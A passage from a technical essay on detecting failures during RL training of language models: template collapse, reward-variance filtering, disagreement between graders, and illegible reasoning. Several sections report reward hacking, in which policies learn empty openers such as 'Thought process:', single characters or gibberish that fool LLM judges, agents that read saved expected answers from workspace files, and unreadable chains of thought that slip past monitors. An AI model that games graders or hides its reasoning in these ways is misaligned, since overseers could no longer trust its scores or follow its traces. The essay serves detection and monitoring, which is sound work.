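Entropy gave some sign of the problem in that run. The text of *RAGEN-2* describes it as elevated throughout, but a chart caption says it spiked while mutual information degraded. An earlier paper by the same group, *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), had linked rapid rises in entropy to collapsed reasoning. A developer might have caught the problem by watching for large changes in entropy in either direction, but would have missed it by watching only for a fall.

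The team also compared runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and amounts of filtering. The best proxy for mutual information had a rank correlation of +0.39 with the success rate, compared with between −0.11 and −0.14 for entropy measures. That proxy was a variant of the matched-minus-marginal estimate that samples from all turns and divides by the spread of marginal scores.

A rank correlation of 0.39 is modest. The order of the runs by mutual information accounts for about 15% (0.39 squared) of the variation in their order by success. If mutual information and success follow a joint normal distribution, then in a random pair of runs, the one with higher mutual information would be more successful about 63% of the time. Picking the run with lower entropy would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The 0.39 is also the highest correlation among several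 proxies, which biases it upward, and a correlation of that size needs about 26 independent runs to be significant at the 5% level. Mutual information therefore predicts success better than entropy in this comparison, but it's a weak basis for stopping a run.

*RAGEN-2* offers shrinking traces as a further sign of template collapse and charts the decline in eight sets of runs. One set used the team's remedy on Sokoban and largely preserved mutual information, so traces can also shrink when the model hasn't collapsed. The first RAGEN paper suggests that this may happen because the reasoning contributes little. Its Sokoban traces shrank from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps, but a model trained to act without reasoning succeeded almost as often (20.7% compared with 21.5%), so losing most of the reasoning probably did little harm.

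### Reward variance as a warning sign

The spread of rewards within a group, which von Csefalvay also recommends watching, is much easier to measure than mutual information. The idea of using it as an early warning for agents comes from the first RAGEN paper. The models in that paper began with varied reasoning and ended up repeating fixed phrases, a failure the paper calls the echo trap. The table shows when the standard deviation of the rewards changed in three PPO runs. Bandit is a one-turn choice between two gambles.

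| Task | Spread of rewards | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | Fell sharply at step 40 | Collapsed at step 90 |
| Bandit | Reached its lowest point at about step 70 | Peaked at step 120 |
| Sokoban | Collapsed near step 10 | Collapsed near step 10 |

The warning came 50 steps early in FrozenLake and not at all in Sokoban. In Bandit, the average reward peaked 50 steps after the low point, so stopping at the low point would have missed the run's best result. The spread also disappears when the model succeeds, and FrozenLake performance was near its best when the spread dropped.

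*RAGEN-2* turns the idea into a stopping rule. Training ends if reward variance stays, for five steps in a row, below 10% of its average over the first ten steps. This rule can stop a successful run. If a model's success rate rises from 50% to 98% on every prompt and the reward is 0 or 1, the variance falls from 0.25 to about 0.02, or 8% of its starting value. A developer should check the average reward before ending the run.

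### Why low variance might produce templates

Wang and colleagues explain template collapse as a contest between two parts of each update. The first part, the task gradient, comes from differences in reward, so it weakens when all the rollouts for a prompt earn nearly the same. The paper expresses this as a bound on the task gradient for prompt $x$:

$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x) \rVert \le C\,\sqrt{\text{Var}(R \mid X = x)}$$

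Here $R$ is the reward, and $C$ depends on how strongly the trace probabilities respond to changes in the weights. The second part comes from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, which don't depend on the reward and so keep their full strength. The team argues that these two terms act on every prompt in the same way and gradually erase the differences between prompts when the task gradient is weak.

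An entropy bonus could lower mutual information while entropy looks healthy. By the identity above, the change in mutual information equals the change in $H(Z)$ minus the change in $H(Z \mid X)$. If the bonus adds 0.3 nats of entropy within each prompt but only 0.1 nats across all prompts, mutual information falls by 0.2 nats.

The best support comes from a Sokoban experiment. The team ranked the prompts by reward variance at every step, divided them into quarters, and trained a separate model on each quarter.

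| Training prompts | Success rate | Mutual-information proxy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the team controlled the variance directly. It also shows that entropy can fail as a monitor, since the first and last models had similar entropy but one succeeded about twice as often as the other.

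The experiment shows that low-variance prompts are poor training material, but it doesn't show that the KL and entropy terms are the cause, and other results in the paper make that doubtful. *RAGEN-v2*, a March 2026 draft of the paper by Wang, Gui and colleagues, plots the size of both parts of the update. The axis for the task gradient runs to 24 under PPO and 9 under GRPO, while the axis for the KL and entropy terms stops at 0.1. According to the caption, substantial task gradients persisted even when the variance was close to zero, so the KL and entropy terms can hardly have dominated those updates.

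The KL penalty also depends on the prompt, since it compares the policy with the starting model on the same prompt. *RAGEN-2* proves in an appendix that a policy close enough to the starting model keeps nearly the same mutual information. In the appendix's charts, mutual information also stayed stable in runs that used KL or entropy regularization as a remedy, while it fell in the baseline.

Noise in the task gradient, which the paper lists as a second cause, is a more plausible explanation. GRPO makes the problem worse because it can turn a tiny difference in score into a full-sized advantage, as it did with R1's language reward. Sokoban deducts 0.1 for each action, so if one of four failed rollouts takes one action fewer than the rest, it gets the same advantage as if it alone had solved the puzzle. Such updates reinforce chance differences and don't encourage the model to use the details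 of the prompt.

### Filtering out low-variance prompts

To fix this, the team trains only on the prompts with the most reward variance. At each step, the trainer ranks the prompts by variance and keeps the top ones until they account for 90% of the total variance. If eight prompts have variances of 6, 5, 1, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, the total is 12.7 and the target is 11.43. The first two add up to 11 and the third brings the sum to 12, so the trainer keeps three prompts. In one Sokoban run, it kept 3.2 of 8 prompts on average.

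The table shows the highest success rate during training, without and with the filter, for four sizes of Qwen2.5 trained with PPO. MetaMathQA consists of mathematics questions, and in Countdown the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

| Parameters | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.3% → 26.2% | 19.5% → 19.5% | 10.0% → 9.8% | 23.0% → 22.3% |
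| 1.5 billion | 17.0% → 23.2% | 36.5% → 38.1% | 80.3% → 87.3% | 56.6% → 58.2% |
| 3 billion | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% | 92.6% → 93.2% | 97.9% → 97.9% |
| 7 billion | 42.4% → 47.3% | 85.0% → 84.4% | 84.0% → 95.7% | 97.7% → 98.0% |

The average rose by 4.1 to 6.9 points at every model size, with no clear trend across sizes. Sokoban accounts for much of the gain, and for all of it in the smallest model. Over the full set of experiments, which adds three algorithms, two other text models and a model that can take images, 30 of 40 results improved, 8 got worse and 2 didn't change. The largest gain was on FrozenLake with image input, from 19.5% to 79.0%.

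The size of the Sokoban gain is uncertain. Across the paper's experiments, nominally identical runs of the 3-billion-parameter model peaked between 12.9% and 17% without the filter and between 23.6% and 38% with it. The two ranges don't overlap, so the improvement looks real. Using more prompts per batch produced a similar gain without the filter. The usual batch of 8 prompts with 16 rollouts each reached 15.6% without filtering and 23.6% with it, while dividing the same 128 rollouts among 32 prompts reached 24.2% without filtering. The filter also shortened each step by 26% to 41%, because the trainer computes fewer updates.

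Filtering helps less when the variance comes from chance. As the team made FrozenLake more random, the filter's advantage shrank, and it disappeared once 80% or more of the moves were subject to chance. Filtering also lowered FrozenLake scores under GRPO, by 3 points in one setting and 5 in another. The team attributes this to prompts having similar variances, so that variance is not a good basis for choosing which to drop.

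### High scores for bad runs and low scores for good ones

The filter selects prompts by reward variance and doesn't use mutual information, so its success is little evidence of whether mutual information is a good monitor. A comparison of filtering methods in the paper's appendix tests this more directly, and the results are poor. All the runs trained the 3-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, and the appendix lists retrieval accuracy at each run's best-performing step.

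| Filter | Peak success | Retrieval accuracy | Collapsed later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 54% | Yes |
| Reward variance, top 90% of the total | 38% | 84% | No |
| Reward variance, at least 20% of the highest | 45% | 36% | No |
| Trace length | 16% | 91% | Yes |

The run with the highest retrieval accuracy had the lowest peak success and collapsed, while the run with the lowest retrieval accuracy performed best. Across all twelve distinct settings in the appendix, the rank correlation between retrieval accuracy and peak success is about −0.15. With so few runs, this is no evidence of a relation in either direction. In another experiment, the team kept every prompt but trained only on the best and worst rollouts for each. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the mutual-information proxy fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

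A good method that works on every problem could cause such false alarms because its traces would look alike, but a few details from the problem are usually enough to prevent them. Suppose a 200-token trace contains 190 tokens of standard procedure, equally likely under all eight prompts in the batch, and 10 tokens that restate numbers from the problem, each 1 nat more likely under the true prompt. The trace is then 10 nats more likely under its own prompt than under any other, and retrieval is almost certain to succeed. False alarms are a more serious risk when the prompts in a batch are very similar, because even careful reasoning might fit several of them equally well.

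The same arithmetic shows how the proxy can miss template collapse. A model that copies the puzzle into its trace and then adds generic advice would also score close to 100% on retrieval. The matched-minus-marginal estimate wouldn't reveal the collapse either, because 10 nats already puts it at its ceiling. A developer could reduce this problem by scoring only the part of the trace after any restatement of the puzzle, and by using the same fixed set of clearly different prompts at every checkpoint.

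ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, scheduled a talk on *RAGEN-2* for 6 July 2026. Acceptance is a good sign, but all this evidence comes from the team that proposed the proxies, on models of at most 14 billion parameters and mostly on short tasks. An independent test on a model that writes 10,000-token traces would be especially useful. Small differences in likelihood add up over that many tokens, so retrieval accuracy might stay near 100% even if most of the trace were boilerplate.

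## Disagreement between graders, from lenient judges to wrong answer keys

The metrics in the earlier cases measure what the model writes, and all of them can look normal while the grader rewards wrong answers or rejects right ones. A developer can find such errors by regrading the same rollouts with an independent grader and counting two kinds of disagreement separately: false passes, which only the training grader accepts, and false fails, which only the independent grader accepts.

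### Regrading a sample

At each checkpoint, the developer draws rollouts at random and gives them to the independent grader. Both graders should see the same parts of each rollout, because if only one reads the reasoning, their grades may differ for that reason alone.

Suppose the developer regrades 400 rollouts. The training grader passes 280 of them (70%) and the independent grader passes 220 (55%):

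| | Independent grader passes | Independent grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training grader passes | 208 | 72 |
| Training grader fails | 12 | 108 |

The pass rates differ by 15 percentage points, but the graders disagree on 84 rollouts, or 21%. If $b$ is the number of false passes, $c$ the number of false fails and $N$ the sample size, the standard error of the difference in pass rates is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

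This comes to 2.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point difference is 10.8 to 19.2. Treating the two pass rates as separate samples would give a wider interval, 8.4 to 21.6, because it ignores the graders' agreement on many rollouts. The interval for the disagreement rate is 17% to 25%.

These intervals assume that each rollout comes from a different prompt, but rollouts for the same prompt tend to share mistakes. If the developer took 16 rollouts from each of 25 prompts and the correlation within a prompt were 0.3, the 400 rollouts would give only about as much precision as 73 independent ones.

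Small changes between checkpoints are hard to detect even with a good sample. At a disagreement rate near 21%, two samples of 400 must differ by about 5.6 percentage points for the change to be significant at the 5% level.

It also helps to know how often the independent grader is wrong. Researchers usually report this as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. In the example, the graders agree on 79% of rollouts. Two unrelated graders with the same pass rates would agree on 52%, so kappa is (0.79 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.56. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the independent grader for mathematics and science answers and reported a kappa of 0.93 with human annotators. If half the answers are correct, that means GPT-4o and the annotators disagreed on about 3.5% of them. A 3% disagreement rate between GPT-4o and a training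 grader could therefore be entirely due to GPT-4o's mistakes.

### A judge that accepted "Thought process:"

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case of false passes in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 30,000 questions from a general instruction dataset. The grader, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was given the question, the response and a reference answer, and replied yes or no. During training, response length dropped below 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged.

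The trained model had stopped answering questions. On 5,000 separate questions, 94% of its responses consisted of the words "Thought Process:" and another 3% were "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge passed about 90% of these responses.

A short opener earns more expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the judge accepts openers more often than it accepts the model's real answers. If the judge passes 90% of openers, an opener earns more on problems the model solves half the time, but less on problems the model solves 95% of the time. The incentive to exploit a lenient judge is therefore greatest on hard problems, so a developer should report false passes by problem difficulty.

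Length and KL would also have flagged this run, but neither shows what went wrong. Responses can also become very short because the model has learned to state the answer directly. Regrading with a working independent grader would distinguish the two cases, since it would reject nearly all the openers.

Zhao and colleagues then tested many judges on ten empty responses, including a blank space, a colon, "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in four languages. The table compares each judge's false-pass rate with its agreement with humans on ordinary answers. Multi-sub RM and Master-RM-7B are models fine-tuned for grading.

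| Judge | Kappa with humans | Average false-pass rate | Worst false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

A judge's agreement with humans doesn't reliably predict how often it passes empty responses. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with the annotators almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet it passed more than four times as many empty responses. The agreement test used a model's attempts to solve the problems, which rarely consist of just a colon. RL moves the policy towards whatever the judge accepts, so a developer has to repeat the comparison on current rollouts.

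### Why a larger judge can be easier to fool

In the Qwen2.5 family, false passes were lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, where the judge was almost useless (kappa 0.10). They rose at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models ignore the response and compare the reference answer with their own solution to the question. Since the reference is usually right, it would often match the model's solution, and the model would pass the response.

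To test this, they removed the question from the judge's prompt. For Qwen2.5-72B, the average false-pass rate fell from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on the harder MATH benchmark. On open-ended reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The mathematics results support the explanation, but LLaMA3-70B's results don't fit it well. That model passed 89% of empty responses on AIME competition problems, more than on grade-school arithmetic, although it should be much worse at solving AIME problems itself.

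The prompt may also explain a large conflict between the two papers' results. Huang and colleagues fooled the same Qwen2.5-72B with empty symbols only 0.4% of the time. They mention including the question in the prompt for the verifiers trained to grade, which suggests that the general-purpose models did not see it. A safety test of a judge is therefore informative only if it uses the exact prompt the judge will have in training.

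Asking the judge to reason first did not reliably reduce false passes. With written reasoning and a majority vote over five verdicts, Qwen2.5-72B's false-pass rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Fine-tuning worked better. To train Master-RM, Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions to their first sentences, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data, so the model had generalized at least to similar openers. A policy that trains against it for thousands of steps may still find a different kind of response that it wrongly accepts.

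### A better verifier that produced a worse run

Huang and colleagues measured disagreement between graders while training a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems. At each checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 training problems, generated responses, and compared the average reward from the training grader with the average from GPT-4o.

Most of the training graders had two stages. A program checked each answer first, and a language model rechecked only the answers the program rejected. The language model could therefore pass correct answers that the program had missed, but the only new mistake it could introduce was passing a wrong answer.

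One run used a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier fine-tuned for this job. On a fixed test set of answers that the program had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the verifier accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%. After about 450 training iterations, however, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier rose sharply above the reward from GPT-4o. Towards the end of training, GPT-4o's reward fell steeply, and so did accuracy on the test benchmarks.

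| Grader | Best average over six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Program only | 55.0 |
| Program plus untrained verifier | 57.3 |
| Program plus fine-tuned verifier | 55.6 |

The best checkpoint's score of 55.6 doesn't show the later collapse, since it is still slightly above the score with the program alone. The rewards seem to have diverged before most of the fall in quality, which would make the divergence a useful warning, but Huang and colleagues don't state how many iterations separated the two.

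The model had found two kinds of exploit, writing either a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish. These have opposite effects on length, so a mixture could leave the mean length looking ordinary.

Huang and colleagues also attacked the verifiers directly with prepared responses, but the results would not have predicted which run failed. Gibberish fooled the fine-tuned verifier 10.6% of the time and the untrained one 20.8% of the time, yet only the run with the fine-tuned verifier showed reward hacking. They suggest that the policy was too weak to exploit the untrained verifier. But a policy of the same size exploited the fine-tuned one, so this can't be the whole explanation. With one run per verifier on this dataset, chance may have determined which exploit the model found.

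*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests which of the exploits published by these two groups a policy learns when it trains against a given judge, so that developers can screen judges before a long run. The experiments took about 242 GPU hours.

xVerify-3B-Ia, a different kind of verifier, did well in Huang and colleagues' training runs. It outputs its verdict without writing out any reasoning that a strange response could derail. Its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training, with no late collapse. This is good evidence against widespread hacking, although false passes and false fails could cancel out in the averages.

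### Rubric rewards and reward that climbs alone

Stories and medical advice have no reference answer, so developers often have a language model score them against a rubric, a list of written criteria. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short fiction this way. With a fixed rubric, the training reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its untrained version, as judged by a separate model (GPT-5.2), did not consistently improve.

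Their own method has the judge compare pairs of stories instead of scoring each one, and adds a new criterion every 100 steps. They chose this interval after training models on a single criterion each. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

The two methods also differed in how much the stories repeated themselves:

| Model | n-gram repetition score | Final entropy as a share of initial entropy |
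|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.51 | – |
| Fixed rubric | 13.58 | 0.73 |
| Rubric curriculum | 7.52 | 0.93 |

The score comes from a public tool for detecting stock phrasing and isn't on the same scale as $R_n$. It also measures finished stories, so it may not carry over to reasoning traces. The fixed rubric raised repetition by 18%, far less than the tenfold rises in the code runs with confidence rewards, so an alarm tuned on those runs would not have gone off here.

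Some stories from the rubric-trained model also contained non-English tokens in the middle of English sentences. Motwani and colleagues describe these tokens as reward hacking. A developer could check this by replacing them with ordinary English and having the judge rescore the story. If the score doesn't fall, the tokens are probably a by-product of training.

The fixed-rubric model still beat the untrained model in 57.5% of comparisons on one fiction benchmark, compared with 73.9% for the curriculum-trained model, so it did not fail in the way that Zhao and colleagues' model did. But its reward had stopped indicating whether it was still improving.

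Pairwise rewards make the reward curve even less useful. Each story's reward is the share of other stories in its group that it beats. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average reward is always 0.5, whether the stories are improving or getting worse. A developer therefore can't use rising reward and falling quality as a warning sign, and has to rely on an independent grader from the start.

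For open-ended tasks, though, independent graders often disagree. On another writing benchmark, GPT-5.2 gave the curriculum model a higher rubric score than the untrained one (50.1 to 45.4), while Claude 4.5 Opus gave it a slightly lower score (40.0 to 40.8). Motwani and colleagues also hired three professional annotators, who preferred the curriculum model's stories 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons, so if there were no ties, two annotators disagreed on about 19% of comparisons on average. A 20% disagreement rate between two story judges may therefore be no worse than the rate between two people, whereas in mathematics it would be a serious warning.

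In Verma's run, reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A developer who regraded a sample every 50 steps would have had 26 chances to notice. If the model is exploiting one part of a reward, Verma's remedy is to give credit for good behaviour only when the answer is correct, as in version 5 of the search agent. This works only if the check for correctness is sound.

### Correct answers that the grader rejects

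Graders that follow fixed rules often fail correct answers. A program may not match "180 minutes" with "3 hours" or 0.5π with 90°. Huang and colleagues tested three widely used programs on responses from a strong 32-billion-parameter model. The answers that the programs accepted were right more than 99% of the time, but on average the programs accepted only 86% of correct answers. That average fell to 78% on Skywork-OR1, a harder set of mathematics problems, and one program accepted only 47% of correct answers to general science questions.

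These errors can distort training. Suppose all four rollouts in a group are correct, but the program rejects one because of its format. The scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the rejected rollout gets an advantage of −1.73. Training then makes every token of its sound reasoning less likely. Over time the model may learn to write answers in the format the program accepts. The number of false fails would then drop even though neither the grader nor the model's mathematics had improved.

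When Huang and colleagues added the untrained language-model verifier to the program, their benchmark average rose by 2.3 points and training took 25.7% longer. The gain was 3.6 points with general science questions, where the program missed more than half of the correct answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared models trained with each kind of grader and likewise found that a strong model-based verifier matters most when the answers are difficult to check.

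False fails can also come from the reference answer. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that a program can change a mathematical expression when it parses the reference, then compare every response with the altered version. The team ran four verifiers on rollouts from one model and counted how many each accepted. This check takes few resources and can find such faults before training.

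### Wrong answer keys and answer thrashing

A mislabelled problem is worse than an unrecognized format, because the grader rejects every correct answer and rewards a particular wrong one. Suppose that 15 of 16 rollouts on such a problem reach the true answer and score 0, while one makes an error that happens to match the key and scores 1. The incorrect rollout gets an advantage of 3.87, and each correct one gets −0.26. If the problem recurs often enough in training, the model may learn to give the keyed answer even when its own working leads to a different one.

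In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic reports a failure of this kind, which it calls answer thrashing. In its reasoning trace, the model went back and forth between the answer it had computed and a different one, and Anthropic linked this to a training problem whose answer was labeled incorrectly. The case shows that a wrong answer key can make the reasoning itself unstable. It also differs from the usual worry about graders, because the model's mathematics was right and the score was wrong.

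An ordinary disagreement check would miss a wrong answer key. In Huang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o and the human annotators compared each response with the reference answer, as did the annotators in Zhao and colleagues' study. A second grader given the same wrong key will reach the same wrong verdict, so the disagreement rate on that problem will be zero.

The independent grader can find wrong keys only if it works without them. A developer can have a strong model solve a sample of the problems and then compare its answers with the key. The developer can also list the problems on which most rollouts give the same answer and the grader rejects it. Someone then has to check each problem on the list, because a model can be consistently wrong. In He and colleagues' experiment with 32 such problems, the majority answer was almost always incorrect.

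Thrashing may also be measurable in the trace. A program could extract each final result the model states and count the traces that switch between two values more than once. Some switching is healthy, as when a model finds and corrects an error, so the count is most useful when tracked separately for each problem. If switching becomes more common on one problem at each checkpoint but stays the same on most others, that problem's label is worth checking.

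### When both graders are wrong

Language-model judges can share weaknesses. On grade-school arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B passed the response "Thought process:" 90.9% of the time and LLaMA3-70B passed it 86.5% of the time. Suppose a policy collapsed into writing only that, with one of these models as the training grader and the other as the independent one. Every response would be worthless, but the graders' pass rates would differ by only 4.4 points. They would disagree on between 4.4% and 22.6% of responses, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped. GPT-4o passed the same response 21.1% of the time, so it would disagree with Qwen2.5-72B on at least 69.8% of responses.

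The independent grader should therefore be of a different kind from the training grader. If a language model supplies the reward, a program that checks the final answer is a good independent grader when the answers can be verified automatically.

A developer can also plant responses whose correct verdict is known. Blank answers, single symbols and generic openers should fail, and correct answers rewritten in unusual formats should pass. This tests the training grader without relying on a second one. The test covers only exploits someone has thought of, so people still need to read some rollouts that both graders pass.

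Some exploits produce correct answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that found saved results from earlier evaluations, including the expected answers, in their workspace files. Across six test suites, the exploited runs all scored 100%, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% for clean runs. Any grader that compares answers with the key would mark these runs as perfect. The sudden jump to 100% and the agents' written reasoning were better evidence of the exploit.

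The same paper shows how a developer can overestimate an independent grader's accuracy. Its judge agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune the judge's prompt, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. Developers should therefore measure a grader's accuracy on examples that weren't used to tune its prompt.

### Disagreement that rises without any hacking

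The disagreement rate can also rise because the model improves. Suppose a grading program marks 14% of correct answers wrong and never accepts a wrong one. These false fails make up 4.2% of all rollouts when the model solves 30% of problems, and 8.4% when it solves 60%. Disagreement doubles even though the grading program is no worse.

Harder tasks have a similar effect. If the model still solves 60% of problems but its answers become more complicated and the program now misses 22% of the correct ones, disagreement rises to 13.2%. A developer who watched only total disagreement might suspect reward hacking and stop a healthy run.

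Dividing false fails by the number of rollouts that the independent grader accepts, and false passes by the number that it rejects, removes part of this problem. In the example with 400 rollouts, these rates are 12 out of 220 (5.5%) and 72 out of 180 (40%). For the program in the last two paragraphs, the false-fail rate would stay at 14% as the model improved and rise to 22% only when the answers became harder to check.

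As with language mixing, the probe set helps to separate a change in the prompts from a change in the model. If the false-pass rate rises on the probe set as well as on training rollouts, the model has probably started to write something that the training grader wrongly accepts, and the disputed rollouts should show what it is. If the rate rises only on training rollouts, the prompts may have changed, or the model may have found an exploit that works only on problems like those in training.

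## Unreadable reasoning that still reaches correct answers

Comparing two answer checkers can't reveal nonsensical reasoning that ends in a correct answer. Repetition and language-mix rates can reveal some of it, but not a string of unrelated English words. Detecting that requires measuring legibility, which is how easily a person or another model can follow the trace as written. Researchers usually have a language model score legibility, but the best-known set of scores turned out to depend heavily on the software that ran the models.

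### Scoring 14 models

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested ten reasoning models and four others on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with the answer options removed to make them harder. GPT-4o scored the traces, giving higher scores to less legible text. Text scoring 3 contained some condensed phrasing, text scoring above 5 was difficult to monitor, and in text scoring 8 the model reached its answer in the middle of unrelated words.

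R1-Zero had an average illegibility score of 4.59, R1 4.30 and Alibaba's QwQ 3.78. These three models often lapsed into random words and non-English characters, then wrote the final answer in coherent prose. The six Claude models were much more legible. DeepSeek-V3, the model that DeepSeek trained into R1, almost never wrote illegible text, which Jose took as a sign that RL caused the illegibility.

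Traces usually started out legible and became less so. Harder questions also produced less legible traces, even after Jose adjusted for length. Position matters when comparing checkpoints because traces often get longer during training. Suppose the first two chunks of every trace score 2 and all later chunks score 5. A two-chunk trace averages 2 and a six-chunk trace averages 4, although the writing is equally legible at each position. A developer should therefore compare chunks at the same position across checkpoints.

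### The same model on another server

Jose used R1 through Targon, a company that runs open models for paying users. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (nostalgebraist, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same code but a different company, Novita. Average illegibility fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no trace scored above 5. The few that scored 5 did so because of things like dense chemical notation and repetitive explanations.

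Novita's version also got more answers right (40.5%, compared with 36.6% for Targon's) and fewer wrong (28.8%, compared with 40.3%). The gap was widest on the questions where Targon's traces averaged 7 or more, with 78% of Targon's answers wrong and 48% of Novita's. Targon's setup was probably faulty, and much of R1's apparent illegibility came from that fault. Jose found the argument convincing and conceded that the paper doesn't support some of its claims. He thinks the QwQ results are less sensitive to the provider but isn't confident.

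The sampling engine can therefore distort legibility as badly as it distorts entropy. If legibility drops after a developer changes engines between two checkpoints, running the older checkpoint on the new engine can help show whether the change caused the drop.

The judge is another source of error. Jose later heard that GPT-4o had inflated its scores for some reasoning that was readable but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) also describes the limits of language-model judges and the difficulty of reproducing illegible reasoning in open models. A developer can calibrate a judge with passages of known quality, such as a clear proof full of notation and the same proof with its words shuffled.

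### What the 53% figure measures

Jose also tested whether the illegible text contributed to QwQ's answers. He divided each trace into chunks of about 5,000 characters, cut it off at the first chunk that scored 6 or more, closed the reasoning section and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 53%. It's unclear from the abstract whether this fall is relative or in percentage points. If accuracy started at 60%, for example, a relative fall would leave 28% and a fall in points would leave 7%.

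The figure measures the value of everything after the cut, including any readable reasoning there. If a model solves a problem in five steps and nonsense words first appear in step three, the cut removes steps three to five, and the model may fail even if the nonsense was useless. Jose got similar results with 500-character chunks, so the drop doesn't seem to come from losing readable text in the same large chunk as the nonsense. But with smaller chunks, the cut still removed all the later steps.

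A fairer test would delete only the meaningless words. A model may perform worse on edited text simply because it would never have written it, so the developer would also fine-tune one copy of the model on edited traces and another on the originals, then compare their accuracy. One critic was 90% confident that accuracy would fall by no more than 3%. Jose, who had not run the test, expected a larger loss for the most garbled traces and warned that even capable models struggle to tell which words matter.

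In a more informative experiment, Jose sampled 100 QwQ responses to each question and compared the legible and illegible ones. If illegible reasoning worked better, the illegible responses should have been correct more often, but the correlation between legibility and correctness was close to zero, averaging 0.061. Comparing responses to the same question removes the effect of difficulty, so this is fairly good evidence that writing illegibly did not make QwQ more accurate when it could have written legibly.

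### Attempts to train illegible reasoning on purpose

A team in the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI-safety research, tried to create reasoning that was unreadable but useful. They trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter distilled versions of R1 on mathematics with GRPO, usually with 128 questions per step and five rollouts per question. Another model, Grok 4 Fast, rated readability from 0 to 100.

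A high sampling temperature was the most effective setting for producing odd tokens. At a temperature of 1.5 with an entropy bonus of 0.005, the traces contained more and more of them while accuracy on grade-school arithmetic rose or held steady. At 1.3, or without the bonus, the team saw few or no odd tokens.

The effect of temperature on rare tokens may explain such a sharp change. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 99.9% and divides the other 0.1% evenly among 10,000 irrelevant tokens. The chance of sampling an irrelevant token is then 4% at a temperature of 1.3 and 18% at 1.5. A model that samples irrelevant tokens in every sentence has to learn to reason despite them.

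The small model did seem to learn this. The team judged the nonsense words irrelevant to the answer, and coherent steps continued between them. In a longer run on about 64,000 more varied problems, the model trained at a temperature of 1.5 without an entropy bonus eventually used some nonsense even when sampled at a temperature of 1. The team doesn't know why the bonus was necessary in one setting but not the other. It also calls the setup unrealistic, because high temperature damaged the text of the final answers as well as the reasoning.

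The team next made the KL coefficient negative, which rewards the model for moving away from its starting point. Many models still solved the problems correctly but added hundreds of repeated punctuation marks or random tokens at the end, an easy way to increase divergence without risking the answer. At a temperature of 0.3 and a coefficient of −0.05, the traces often stayed fully legible through two passes over the data. A developer who watched only KL could not have told which of these outcomes a large value represented.

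Length budgets were the most realistic of the three pressures, since many developers use them. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.002 for each token above or below a target. With a mix of 10-token and 500-token targets, the larger model cut its responses on the 10-token problems to about 270 tokens and still got 86.5% right. With a target of 50 tokens on every problem, it eventually stopped doing useful work and adjusted its text to hit the target exactly.

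The reward explains that failure. A correct 300-token solution gets a reward of 0.5, so a model that is right 85% of the time at that length averages 0.35. Guessing in 50 tokens averages more if the guesses are right more than 35% of the time. When every answer in a group is wrong, only length determines the advantages.

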